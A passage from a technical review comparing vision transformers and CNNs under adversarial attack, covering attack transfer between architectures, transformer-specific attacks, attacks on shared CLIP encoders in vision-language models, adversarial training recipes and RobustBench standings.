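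How well an attack transfers also depends on the target model. BiT-M-R152x4, the largest CNN in the test, misclassified 24% to 27% of the adversarial images whichever model they were built on, including the other BiT.

Image size mattered about as much as architecture. The rates of 11.8% and 34.3% are for a ViT-L/16 that takes 512-by-512-pixel images. For the 224-pixel version, they are 8.4% and 40.0%, an even larger asymmetry. Attacks from the 224-pixel ViT-L/16 fooled ViT-B/16 90.9% of the time, while those from the 512-pixel version fooled it only 28.0% of the time, about as often as they fooled ResNet-50 (28.4%). Shrinking a 512-pixel adversarial image to fit a 224-pixel model probably blurs the perturbation.

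### Explanations for the asymmetry

Shao and colleagues found the same pattern using FGSM alone, at radii up to 0.1. Attacks computed on CNNs did little damage to ViTs, while attacks computed on ViTs transferred better and, at large radii, could be stronger than attacks computed on CNNs. Attacks also transferred easily between models with similar structures. The study's matrix of results makes CNNs look somewhat weaker than they are, because it reports the target's error rate on all test images, including those misclassified without an attack. ShuffleNet, a small CNN, misclassifies about 31% of images with no attack, compared with 21% for ViT-L/16.

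Shao and colleagues use their frequency results to explain the asymmetry. ViTs respond less to fine-grained patterns, which tend to be specific to one network, so an attack on a ViT has to use coarser features, which other models are more likely to share. This explanation is an assumption that they didn't test directly.

In Mahmood and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, attacks built on a hybrid of a ResNet and a ViT fooled BiT-M-R50x1 61.0% of the time, compared with 43.4% for attacks built on ViT-B/16. This result fits the explanation poorly, because Shao and colleagues found such a hybrid almost as sensitive to fine detail as a CNN, which should make it a worse source than a standard ViT. However, the hybrid contains convolutional layers, so it may share features with the BiT that a standard ViT lacks.

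To compare decision boundaries, Mahmood and colleagues took one image per dataset, changed it step by step along the loss gradient and along a random direction, and plotted the class that each model chose. The plots look different for ViTs, BiTs and ResNets. Different boundaries would explain why attacks transfer poorly between families, but not why they transfer worse one way than the other.

Training also affects how well attacks transfer, and a transformer without pre-training can be a worse stand-in for another transformer than a CNN is. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker queried ViT-L/16 for labels on 10% of the training images, trained a stand-in model on them, and used attacks made on the stand-in against ViT-L/16. ViT-L/16 kept 53.0% accuracy when the stand-in was a ViT-B/32 pre-trained on 14 million images, 84.4% when it was the CNN VGG-16, and 92.4% when it was a ViT-B/32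 without pre-training.

### Defending with a ViT and a CNN together

If few adversarial images fool both a ViT and a CNN, a defender can combine them. Mahmood and colleagues paired ViT-L/16 with a large BiT and picked one at random to classify each image. On ImageNet, an attack computed on the ViT alone fools the ViT every time and the BiT 26.3% of the time. The attack's expected success rate against the pair is the average of the two, about 63%. This seems to leave the pair with 37% accuracy, where either model alone would have none.

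But an attacker with access to both models can attack them together. Mahmood and colleagues' Self-Attention Gradient Attack (SAGA) takes steps of size α along a blend of the two gradients:

$$x^{t+1} = x^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sgn}\big(a\,\nabla_x L_{\text{CNN}} + b\,\phi \odot \nabla_x L_{\text{ViT}}\big)$$

$a$ and $b$ set the balance between the models, and φ maps how much attention each part of the image receives. To compute φ, SAGA mixes each layer's attention weights with the identity matrix, which represents the content a token keeps, then multiplies the results across layers and by the image. No entry of φ is negative, so the map never reverses the direction in which the ViT's gradient would move a pixel. It only changes which model's gradient determines the pixel's direction when the two gradients point in opposite directions.

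SAGA succeeded 74.0% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 84.4% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. For ImageNet, Mahmood and colleagues report 91.8% in their main text, but their detailed results imply 87.3%. The attack's success depended heavily on how the two models' gradients were weighted. With equal weights on ImageNet, accuracy under attack was 0.2% for the BiT and 56.7% for the ViT. When the ViT's gradient received 99% of the weight, accuracy was 12.0% for the BiT and 13.3% for the ViT. The attention map's contribution is unclear because the simpler blended attack used for comparison left out both the map and the tuned weights.

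The pair did much better against attackers without access to the models' weights. RayS, which uses only the predicted class, was allowed 10,000 queries per image. Against it, the pair raised accuracy by 66.5 points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet. A stronger attacker on CIFAR-10 had all the training data, labelled it by querying the pair, and fine-tuned a pre-trained ViT-B/32 on those labels as a stand-in. The pair still kept 57% accuracy, 26.2 points more than a single model. It lost almost no accuracy on clean images, averaging 85.4% on ImageNet.

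These gains may overstate the protection that low transfer provides. Because the system picks a model at random, the same image can receive different labels on different queries, which could disrupt RayS even if the two models had similar weaknesses. An attacker who can submit an image repeatedly also needs to fool only one of the two models. The tests also didn't include the obvious next step of running SAGA on the attacker's own ViT and CNN and transferring the result.

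### Attacks designed for transformers

Low transfer from a ViT can mean that its weaknesses are peculiar to it, or that the attack used the model badly. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, argue for the latter. An ordinary attack raises the loss of the final class token only. But a ViT has a class token after every block, and the final classifier can read any of them:

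$$F_k = (f_1 \circ f_2 \circ \dots \circ f_k) \circ g, \qquad k = 1, \dots, n$$

Here $f_1$ to $f_k$ are the first $k$ blocks, applied in order, and $g$ is the classifier. A twelve-block DeiT yields twelve classifiers. The attack, called a self-ensemble, raises the loss of all twelve at once. A perturbation that misleads the model at many depths is less likely to depend on quirks of its last layers.

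The early classifiers are nearly useless as they stand, because training fitted $g$ only to the final token. In DeiT, the first six blocks give almost zero accuracy. Naseer and colleagues therefore add a small module after each block and train only these modules, for one epoch. Each module passes the image tokens through a convolutional block, averages them and adds the result to an adjusted class token. These are the fooling rates of attacks from DeiT-B on ResNet152, at a radius of 16/255 and in per cent:

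| Attack | Ordinary | Self-ensemble | Self-ensemble with modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 25.6 | 32.8 | 49.1 |
| PGD with momentum | 44.7 | 54.3 | 70.2 |
| PGD with momentum and random resizing | 59.1 | 78.4 | 84.9 |

With the full method, attacks built on larger models also transferred better. Ordinary momentum attacks built on DeiT-Ti, DeiT-S and DeiT-B all fooled ResNet152 about 45% of the time. Adding the self-ensemble and modules raised the rates to 54.0%, 61.7% and 70.2%, respectively. The larger models evidently contained more transferable information than the ordinary attack could use.

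Part of the gain might come from the convolutional blocks in the modules, which make the source model slightly more like its target. But the self-ensemble alone, which adds no convolution, accounts for about three quarters of the gain when the attack includes resizing. It accounts for less than a third with plain PGD.

Another method changes how the attack computes its gradient. A small change to the image alters an attention output $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}v_j$ in two ways:

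$$\partial o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\partial v_j + \sum_j v_j\,\partial A_{ij}$$

The Pay No Attention attack, from *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021), drops the last sum by treating the attention weights as constants. The paper argues that gradients through these weights make a perturbation depend on complex interactions between input patches, and cites earlier evidence that such interactions reduce transfer. Lovisotto and colleagues' patch attack instead strengthens the signal through the attention scores, which helps to break the model it targets. An attack's success on one transformer may therefore be a poor guide to how well it transfers to other models.

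A follow-up, *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Restructure Embedded Patches* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2022), also starts from the observation that attacks computed on ViTs transfer poorly to other architectures. Its attack rearranges the embedded patches so that attention forms more varied connections between them.

### Better sources for attacking ViTs

These methods help attacks computed on transformers, but transferring attacks from convolutional networks to transformers remained difficult. In Naseer and colleagues' tests, a momentum attack computed on VGG19 fooled ViT-L only 12.8% of the time, and random resizing raised this to 16.9%.

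Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, obtained far higher rates by using a CNN that had undergone adversarial training. They ran a momentum attack at 16/255 from two ResNet-50 models, with and without randomly resizing and padding the image at every step. These are the error rates of the targets on 1,000 ImageNet images, in per cent, including images that the targets misclassified without an attack:

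| Source | Resizing | InceptionV3 (CNN) | ConvNeXt-B (CNN) | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | No | 51.9 | 48.3 | 34.9 | 40.9 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | Yes | 66.5 | 64.6 | 49.2 | 54.1 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | No | 86.0 | 66.9 | 82.3 | 68.6 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Yes | 80.9 | 50.7 | 75.5 | 55.5 |

Both transformers were harder to fool than both CNNs when the attacks were built on a standard ResNet-50. When the attacks were built on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 without resizing, ViT-B/16 was nearly as easy to fool as InceptionV3 and easier than ConvNeXt-B. The architectures therefore don't make low transfer from CNNs to ViTs unavoidable.

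Attacks transferred best when the model used to build them had received very light adversarial training. Swin-B's error rate was 41.2% under attacks built on a standard ResNet-50, 88.4% when the ResNet-50 had been trained against changes of up to 0.5/255, and 44.4% when it had been trained against changes of up to 8/255.

The title refers to the opposite effects of resizing, which helped the standard source by 14.6 points on average and hurt the adversarially trained one by 10.3. Jiang and Chen suggest that a standard model's gradient is noisy, and averaging over resized versions of the image removes some of the noise. An adversarially trained model's gradient may have little noise to remove, so resizing mainly distorts it. The effect of resizing was smaller on CIFAR-10 and close to zero on CIFAR-100.

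Their measurements also bear on why ViTs are good sources. They used cosine similarity to compare a model's gradient at an image with its gradients at slightly altered copies. ViT-B/16 scored 0.90, the highest of eight standard models, compared with 0.64 for ResNet-50 and at least 0.98 for adversarially trained models. Its gradients also had the smallest share of high frequencies among the standard models. ViT-B/16 is closer than ResNet-50 to the adversarially trained models on both measures, which fits Shao and colleagues' explanation. Swin-B's similarity was only 0.36, which Jiang and Chen attribute to its shifted windows. Such unstable gradients might help explain why PGD missed so many adversarial examples for Swin.

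Simple attacks built on an ordinary CNN therefore still transfer poorly to a ViT, but a defender can't rely on this when the attacker can choose the source model. The exact rates also depend on how the attack is implemented. Under a nominally identical attack from the adversarially trained ResNet-50, Swin-B's error rate was 68.6% with one software library and 42.2% with another that had different default settings.

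### Shared encoders in vision-language models

Attackers sometimes don't need to transfer an attack between architectures. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about images, combine different language models with the same public image encoder, often the transformer from OpenAI's CLIP. *PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker has this encoder but not the language model.

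Their attack changes the encoder's output tokens. If $v_j$ is a token of the clean image and $v'_j$ the same token after the attack, it maximises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_j w_j\big[-\cos(v_j, v'_j) + \lambda\cos(v'_j, p_j)\big]$$

The first term moves each token away from its original direction. The second moves it towards $p_j$, which is taken from the average features of a group of very different images, and λ balances the two terms. The weights $w_j$ are larger for tokens that receive more attention from the class token. The attack recalculates these weights after 50 of its 150 steps because attention shifts as the image changes.

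The attack lowered the captioning score of LLaVA-1.5-7B on a standard test from 115.5 to 6.1, and its question-answering accuracy from 74.5% to 33.9%, at a radius of only 2/255. Averaged over five tests, scores fell by 77.1%. Mei and colleagues report that M-Attack, a transfer attack without access to the encoder, did less damage even at 16/255, so access still makes an attack much more effective. These results concern reused components and don't show that attacks now transfer freely between CNNs and transformers.

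Scores on two newer models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B, fell by an average of 38.0% at the larger radius of 8/255, although some of the tests were different. The attack also tends to fail when the language model can answer without the image. For example, the model may still answer "black and white" when asked about the colour of a zebra, even if the encoder's features are badly distorted.

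## Adversarially trained transformers and CNNs

Transformers and CNNs trained without adversarial examples both fail at 4/255, the standard perturbation radius for ImageNet, so comparing them at that radius requires adversarially trained networks. DeiT-S and ResNet-50 tied there once both used GELU, but each had only about 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Better training recipes and newer CNNs have since raised accuracy to around 50% for networks of similar size, so the two architectures should be compared again.

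### Attacks that the training didn't include

Adversarial training fits a network to one kind of change. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, took networks trained against changes of up to 4/255 per colour value and attacked them in five other ways. One attack limits the Euclidean length of the change to 2, and another limits the sum of all the absolute changes to 75. Both let the attacker change a few values a lot. An attacker who spends the Euclidean budget on fewer than about 16,000 of an image's 150,528 colour values can change them by more than 4/255 each. The remaining attacks repaint 100 scattered pixels, one square of 16 by 16 pixels, or a border two pixels wide. The accuracies on 1,000 images, in per cent, were:

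| Attack | ResNet-50 with GELU | ResNet-50, modified | ConvNeXt-T | DeiT-S | XCiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9 | 69.9 | 70.7 | 66.4 | 72.8 |
| 4/255 per value | 36.7 | 44.0 | 46.2 | 35.6 | 41.7 |
| Euclidean, 2 | 19.2 | 34.3 | 30.6 | 40.1 | 45.3 |
| Sum, 75 | 3.9 | 11.2 | 9.2 | 21.7 | 22.2 |
| 100 pixels | 6.6 | 14.5 | 16.4 | 24.5 | 20.8 |
| Square | 16.3 | 17.1 | 21.9 | 21.4 | 18.7 |
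| Border | 24.3 | 20.8 | 18.7 | 25.8 | 21.6 |

XCiT is a transformer with convolutional layers in every block, and its attention compares feature channels instead of tokens. ConvNeXt-T, a CNN, was the most accurate model against the attack used in training, about ten points ahead of DeiT-S. Both transformers, XCiT and DeiT-S, were more accurate than all the CNNs against L2, L1 and 100-pixel attacks. Under the L1 attack, DeiT-S was more than five times as accurate as ResNet-50.

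The ten-point lead isn't a fair measure of the architectures because the networks were trained differently. Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S with one attack step per update, while Croce and Hein trained the three CNNs with two or three steps, starting from networks that had already had ordinary training. ResNet-50 scored 36.7% under both regimes, but later results show that ViTs gain a lot from starting with a network that has had ordinary training.

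### From ResNet to ConvNeXt, one component at a time

To find out which parts mattered, Croce and Hein rebuilt ResNet-50 towards ConvNeXt and trained each version adversarially for 16 epochs. One of the changes replaces ResNet's first layers with a patch stem, which cuts the image into squares that don't overlap, as a ViT does. Another introduces depth-wise convolution, in which each filter processes a single channel, and widens the network to keep its size about the same. These are some of the results, in per cent:

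| Version | Clean | 4/255 per value | Euclidean, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7 | 28.1 | 16.7 |
| With GELU | 61.8 | 29.6 | 13.6 |
| With depth-wise convolution | 63.0 | 28.5 | 19.6 |
| With patch stem | 61.4 | 27.4 | 35.4 |
| With patch stem and GELU | 64.4 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| With all three | 64.6 | 35.0 | 38.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 65.2 | 37.9 | 29.5 |

The patch stem alone raised accuracy under the Euclidean attack from 16.7% to 35.4%, but didn't improve accuracy under the attack used in training. GELU alone made little difference to either. Together they raised accuracy at 4/255 by 5.3 points, far more than the sum of their separate effects. Much of the transformers' advantage under the Euclidean attack may therefore come from how they divide the image into patches, which a CNN can copy. However, the modified ResNet-50, with all three changes, was still only half as accurate as DeiT-S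 under the summed limit, so the patch stem doesn't account for everything.

Croce and Hein conjecture that the stem helps because it works on small groups of values. For any change $x$ to $d$ values,

$$\|x\|_\infty \le \|x\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|x\|_\infty$$

where $\|x\|_\infty$ is the largest single change and $\|x\|_2$ the Euclidean length. For a whole image, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388, so the two limits can describe very different attacks. For a square of 4 by 4 pixels, which has 48 values, it is about 7. If the network handles each square separately, training against one limit should prepare it better for the other.

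Most of the remaining steps to ConvNeXt had smaller effects, but two sharply lowered accuracy under the Euclidean attack. The inverted bottleneck, a block that is widest in the middle, lowered it from 39.3% to 28.9%, and the next step, which removed some activation and normalisation layers, raised it to 37.0%. Layer Scale, which multiplies each block's output by learned factors, lowered it from 36.7% to 29.5% but raised accuracy at 4/255 from 36.5% to 37.9%. None of the versions contains attention, so the experiment can show how robust a CNN can become without it, but not how adding it would change the results.

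### A stronger attack on one square

Croce and Hein also revisited the attack that repaints one square of the image, against which ordinary DeiT models had looked much weaker than ResNets. Their version tries the square in all 196 positions aligned with the token grid and in 169 positions where it covers a quarter of each of four neighbouring tokens. It runs 20 steps in every position, then another 480 in the most promising fifth. Instead of the cross-entropy, it maximises the margin between the highest-scoring wrong class and the true class.

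Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 0.0% accuracy, ResNet-50 1.2% and XCiT-S 4.1%. Fu and colleagues had reported 6.3% for DeiT-S and 24.0% for ResNet-50, though on different images. ResNet-50's large lead in their test therefore came mostly from too weak an attack. A weak attack also mostly explains the 13.1% that DeiT-B kept against a square in the top left corner in Lovisotto and colleagues' test. Croce and Hein reduced it to zero without any loss term aimed at attention. Gu and colleagues' matched comparison still shows that an attacker with a fixed position and a fixed number of steps can exploit a single square more easily in DeiT.

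Adversarial training against small changes reversed the order. DeiT-S then kept 21.4% and Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 kept 14.5%, although neither had trained on repainted squares. In the last layer of the ordinary DeiT-S, most heads had similar, sparse attention maps, while in the robust one different heads attended to different parts of the object. More varied heads might be harder for one token to capture, but Croce and Hein didn't measure the queries and keys that would show whether this is true.

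### Convolutional stems

A small stack of convolutions makes a better stem for a transformer than ViT's linear embedding. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) replaces the embedding with four convolutional layers, each of which halves the height and width of the grid and is followed by normalisation and GELU. The output is still a 14 by 14 grid of tokens, but neighbouring tokens now draw on overlapping parts of the image. ConvNeXt starts with 4 by 4 pixel patches, so it needs only two such layers. The change adds fewer than a million parameters to a small network.

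They also trained an isotropic ConvNeXt, which keeps ViT's single grid of tokens but replaces attention with depth-wise convolution. The table gives the accuracy of all three small networks after 300 epochs of adversarial training at 4/255, in per cent, on the 5,000 images that RobustBench uses:

| Network | Stem | 4/255 per value | Euclidean, 2 | Sum, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Patch | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |
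| ViT-S | Convolutional | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Patch | 44.2 | 36.6 | 14.9 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 45.9 | 49.2 | 27.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Patch | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |

With patch stems, ViT-S and the isotropic ConvNeXt were nearly equal under all three attacks. This comparison is the closest available test of attention itself in adversarially trained networks, because the two have the same grid and almost the same number of parameters. With convolutional stems, ViT-S was 2.2 points more accurate at 4/255 and 1.2 points less accurate under the summed limit. The stem mattered much more, as switching from a patch stem to a convolutional one raised every network's accuracy by 10 to 13 points under the Euclidean limit and by at least 9 under the summed one.

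This result is compatible with the component study, because the two compare the patch stem with different convolutional stems. In the component study, the patch stem improved on ResNet's original stem, a single layer of large filters followed by pooling. Here it does worse than a stack of small filters with normalisation and GELU. The result weakens the conjecture about separate squares, because a convolutional stem mixes neighbouring squares from the start and still generalises better. Singh and colleagues leave the reason open.

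Their training recipe contributed even more than the stem. They started from networks already trained on clean ImageNet images, which let them use heavy augmentation from the first epoch, the combination that had made DeiT-S collapse in Bai and colleagues' first attempt. These are the accuracies at 4/255 as they added each part of the recipe, with the original patch stems:

| Training | ViT-S (%) | ConvNeXt-T (%) |
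|---|---|---|
| 50 epochs from random weights, light augmentation | 31.8 | 37.1 |
| Starting from a clean model | 39.1 | 41.6 |
| Heavy augmentation added | 39.2 | 46.5 |
| 300 epochs | 44.0 | 48.6 |

ViT-S gained 12.2 points in total and benefited more than ConvNeXt-T from the clean start and the longer schedule. Heavy augmentation helped only ConvNeXt-T within 50 epochs. ConvNeXt-T led by 7.3 points at the third row of the table, but by only 1.4 points with the full recipe and convolutional stems. The number of attack steps mattered less. After 50 epochs, ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem reached 46.4% with one step per update and 47.5% with two.

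ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B, each with a convolutional stem, about 88 million parameters and 250 epochs of training, reached 56.1% and 54.7% respectively at a per-pixel limit of 4/255. ViT-B led under the Euclidean limit, by 56.3% to 49.1%, and under the summed limit, by 32.1% to 23.3%. Singh and colleagues conclude that neither architecture is a clear winner. ConvNeXt has a slight edge if a defender expects only small changes to every pixel, but ViT looks like the better choice if the kind of change is hard to predict.

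### Swin after adversarial training

Ordinary Swin models did poorly under AutoAttack, but adversarially trained ones are among the most robust networks on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues tested models from other groups, including two pairs in which the same group had trained Swin-B and a competitor for the same number of epochs. The accuracies are in per cent:

| Network | Epochs | 4/255 per value | Euclidean, 2 | Sum, 75 |
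|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 90 | 43.0 | 47.3 | 27.1 |
| Swin-B | 90 | 48.1 | 44.4 | 18.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 300 | 55.8 | 44.7 | 21.2 |
| Swin-B | 300 | 56.2 | 47.9 | 23.9 |

In the first pair, Swin-B beat ViT-B by five points on the attack used in training but did worse on the other two. In the second pair, it was close to ConvNeXt-B on all the attacks. Swin uses attention but behaves more like a modern CNN than like ViT. Like ConvNeXt, it starts with small patches and shrinks the grid in later layers. These features may matter more than the choice between attention and convolution, although the models in each pair also differ in other details. Swin's windowed attention doesn't prevent it from becoming robust.

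### Twenty architectures on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, where the usual radius is 8/255, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, trained 20 architectures adversarially for 100 epochs with the same optimiser and augmentation. They tested each with AutoAttack at 8/255, and with PGD under a Euclidean limit of 1.5 and a summed limit of 40. Their main score is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack. A selection of the results, in per cent:

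| Network | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Euclidean, 1.5 | Sum, 40 | Every attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | 76.0 | 38.2 | 35.8 | 46.1 | 33.5 |
| ViT | 78.8 | 38.0 | 30.9 | 39.3 | 29.2 |
| MLP-Mixer | 62.9 | 31.8 | 29.3 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| VGG | 84.3 | 41.7 | 26.8 | 31.5 | 25.3 |
| Swin | 80.4 | 41.3 | 26.6 | 30.5 | 25.0 |
| WideResNet | 89.5 | 44.1 | 22.6 | 23.7 | 20.9 |
| ResNet | 87.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 15.9 | 14.3 |
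| CvT | 73.8 | 33.7 | 12.8 | 9.3 | 8.8 |

The results follow the same pattern as on ImageNet. ResNet beat ViT by seven points on the attack used in training but classified only half as many images correctly under all the attacks. Swin again falls between the two. Liu, Tang and colleagues suggest that CNNs overfit to the attack they train on.

The two families overlap in the ranking, however. Transformers came both first (PVTv2, whose grid shrinks with depth) and last (CvT, which adds convolutions). MLP-Mixer, which has no attention, beat every CNN in the study on the combined score, and VGG, a plain older CNN, tied with Swin. ResNet's components seem to be at least part of the problem, as Croce and Hein's experiment with the patch stem also suggests. The networks ranged from under 1 million to 56 million parameters, but three pairs of similar size showed the same trend.

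For an explanation, Liu, Tang and colleagues turn to Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. A class that fits them easily can also fit its training data without learning anything general. For linear classifiers with weights of bounded size Θ, adversarial training on $n$ images with $d$ values each raises the complexity by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\Theta\,d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

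where $p$ says how the size of the weights is measured. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values. If $p$ is 2, the factor $d^{1-1/p}$ is about 55, while if $p$ is 1 it is exactly 1. Limiting the weights in the second way tends to push many of them to zero, and the trained PVTv2 and CoAtNet, the two best networks, did have the most weights near zero. But this is a correlation among finished networks, and the proof covers linear classifiers with two classes. It also concerns the step from training images to new images under one attack, whereas the experiment's main finding is about the step from one attack to another.

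### Small datasets and synthetic images

ViT trailed ResNet at 8/255 in that study, and for years the most robust CIFAR-10 models were all WideResNets. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song et al., 2025) attributes this gap to overfitting. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a ViT, which has little built-in knowledge about images, can fit their peculiarities instead of learning what the images in each class have in common.

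Their remedy is 50 million synthetic images from a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into pictures. They reused a set made for WideResNets and trained ViT-B/2, which cuts each image of 32 by 32 pixels into 256 squares of 2 by 2. The training method, TRADES, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

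The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises differences between the probabilities predicted before and after the attack, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The attack takes ten steps per update.

The share of synthetic images had a large effect. After 1,000 epochs with real images only, ViT-B/2 reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% under 40-step PGD. With 80% synthetic images it reached 94.2% and 73.5%. The best robust accuracy came at 90%, compared with the 80% that earlier work had found best for WideResNets. These are the main results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, including WideResNets from other groups:

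| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Synthetic images | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 50 million | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 50 million | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 50 million | 94.92 | 72.52 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 50 million | 94.75 | 72.17 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | Over 267 million | 10,000 | 300 million | 93.68 | 73.71 |
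| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 50 million | 95.76 | 74.94 |

(The abstract gives 74.97% for the last model.) The first two rows use the same data and number of epochs. ViT-B/2 scored 0.62 points higher with a third of the parameters and 56% of the computation per image. Chance alone could produce a difference of that size on 10,000 test images, and so could the choice of β. Wu and colleagues tested five values of β on the test set, and the results ranged from 70.69%, the same as WideResNet's score, to 71.31%. On CIFAR-100 the two networks were even closer, at 42.74% and 42.67%. The evidence supports a tie in robustness, with ViT-B/2 using much less computation per image, which is still a big change from the earlier ranking.

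ViT-L/2's lead of 1.2 points over WideResNet-94-16 is more convincing because the CNN was trained with six times as many distinct synthetic images, and those images were of higher quality. However, the comparison uses one training run of each network.

Wu and colleagues replaced SGD with the newer Lion optimiser, which could have confounded the comparison. They checked this on the smaller WideResNet-28-10, which reached 67.3% with SGD and 67.4% with Lion. ViT-B/2 reached only 75.1% clean accuracy with SGD.

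Wu and colleagues trained on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. It completed 10.34 updates per second for ViT-B/2 and 3.18 for ViT-L/2, using 1,024 images per update. If an epoch means 50,000 images, as the size of CIFAR-10 suggests, the 2,000-epoch run for ViT-B/2 took about two and a half hours and the 10,000-epoch run for ViT-L/2 about 43 hours. Few academic groups have such a machine, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the computing power needed limits who can reproduce the work.

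There is little theory yet on when a robust transformer will overfit. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, from April 2026, studies benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still does well on new data. Earlier work proved that linear classifiers can do this under adversarial training if the perturbations are moderate, and distinguished benign from harmful overfitting in ViTs under ordinary training. The 2026 paper describes robustness guarantees for general transformers as an open problem. If Wu and colleagues are right about why ViT-B/2 did so badly on real images alone, its overfitting was harmful.

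### Cheaper training and its failures

Adversarial training with one attack step instead of ten saves most of the compute, but it can cause catastrophic overfitting, depending on the architecture. Within a few epochs, accuracy under PGD can drop to nearly zero while accuracy under the one-step attack rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. This happened with Croce and Hein's modified ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T, so those networks needed more attack steps. If a comparison trains every network with one step, an architecture may look fragile only because its training failed.

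Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, trace the failure to attacks of a fixed size. A network trained at 8/255 in this way could withstand the one-step attack at 6/255 and fail at 2/255, because it had learned to lower the loss only at the points where the training attack landed. Their method varies the step size. It compares the gradient before the attack, $g$, with the gradient afterwards, $g'$, and computes

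$$\alpha^* = \min\left(\alpha_{\max},\; \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - v}\right), \qquad v \approx \frac{\text{sgn}(g)^{\top} g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

for $v$ below 1, where $v$ is a running average over batches, $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_{\max}$ are constants. If the two gradients agree, $v$ is close to 1 and the step can be large. If the loss surface bends sharply, $v$ falls and the step shrinks. The method then draws a random step between 0 and $\alpha^*$ for every colour value. Since training computes both gradients anyway, this adds almost no cost.

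On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, a small ResNet trained with SORA kept 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 1.9% for two earlier one-step methods. The gain was smaller on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where SORA kept 18.6% and the earlier methods 15.5% and 17.2%. Teymourian and colleagues also tested a ViT and report that SORA matched or beat the other fast methods in every setting without retuning. This could make comparisons between architectures fairer, since the shared hyperparameters would be less likely to favor one of them.

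### The RobustBench standings

The collection of downloadable models described by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, covers most of the leaderboard. Its newest ImageNet entries date from 2024. These are the best of each kind at 4/255:

| Kind | Network | Parameters | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | Swin-L | 197 million | 78.62 | 59.68 |
| Two networks combined | ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L | About 395 million | 81.48 | 58.50 |
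| ConvNeXt | ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 78.02 | 58.48 |
| ViT, convolutional stem | ViT-B | 87 million | 76.30 | 54.66 |
| Transformer with convolutions | XCiT-L12 | 104 million | 73.76 | 47.60 |

The collection doesn't list whether ImageNet models were trained on extra data, so the safest comparison is between networks from the same paper. The Swin-L from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) scored 59.56%, 1.1 points higher than the same paper's ConvNeXt-L, which is the one in the table. The paper's Swin-B scored 0.3 points higher than its ConvNeXt-B. With 5,000 test images, each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so neither lead is reliable evidence of a difference.

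Model size and training matter more than architecture. Swin-L beat Swin-B by 3.4 points in that paper, and the robust accuracy of Swin-B models trained by different groups ranges from 38.3% to 56.2%. The size of the test images also makes a difference comparable to Swin's lead. Singh and colleagues raised ConvNeXt-B from 56.1% to 57.3% by enlarging the images from 224 to 256 pixels, although this also gave the attacker more pixels to change.

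The list has no ViT-L, so ViT's five-point deficit to Swin-L largely reflects model size. Among Base models, ViT-B is 1.5 points behind both Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B. Singh and colleagues trained ViT-B only on the standard ImageNet training set, so extra data did not contribute to its score. They also found that starting from a model pre-trained on ImageNet-21k brought no further benefit.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, RobustBench ranks WideResNet-94-16 first, with 73.71% robust accuracy after training with 300 million synthetic images. Wu and colleagues' ViTs aren't listed, although the score reported for ViT-L/2 would rank first. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) attributes earlier CIFAR-10 records to 50 million additional images, and strong ImageNet results to larger models such as Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L.

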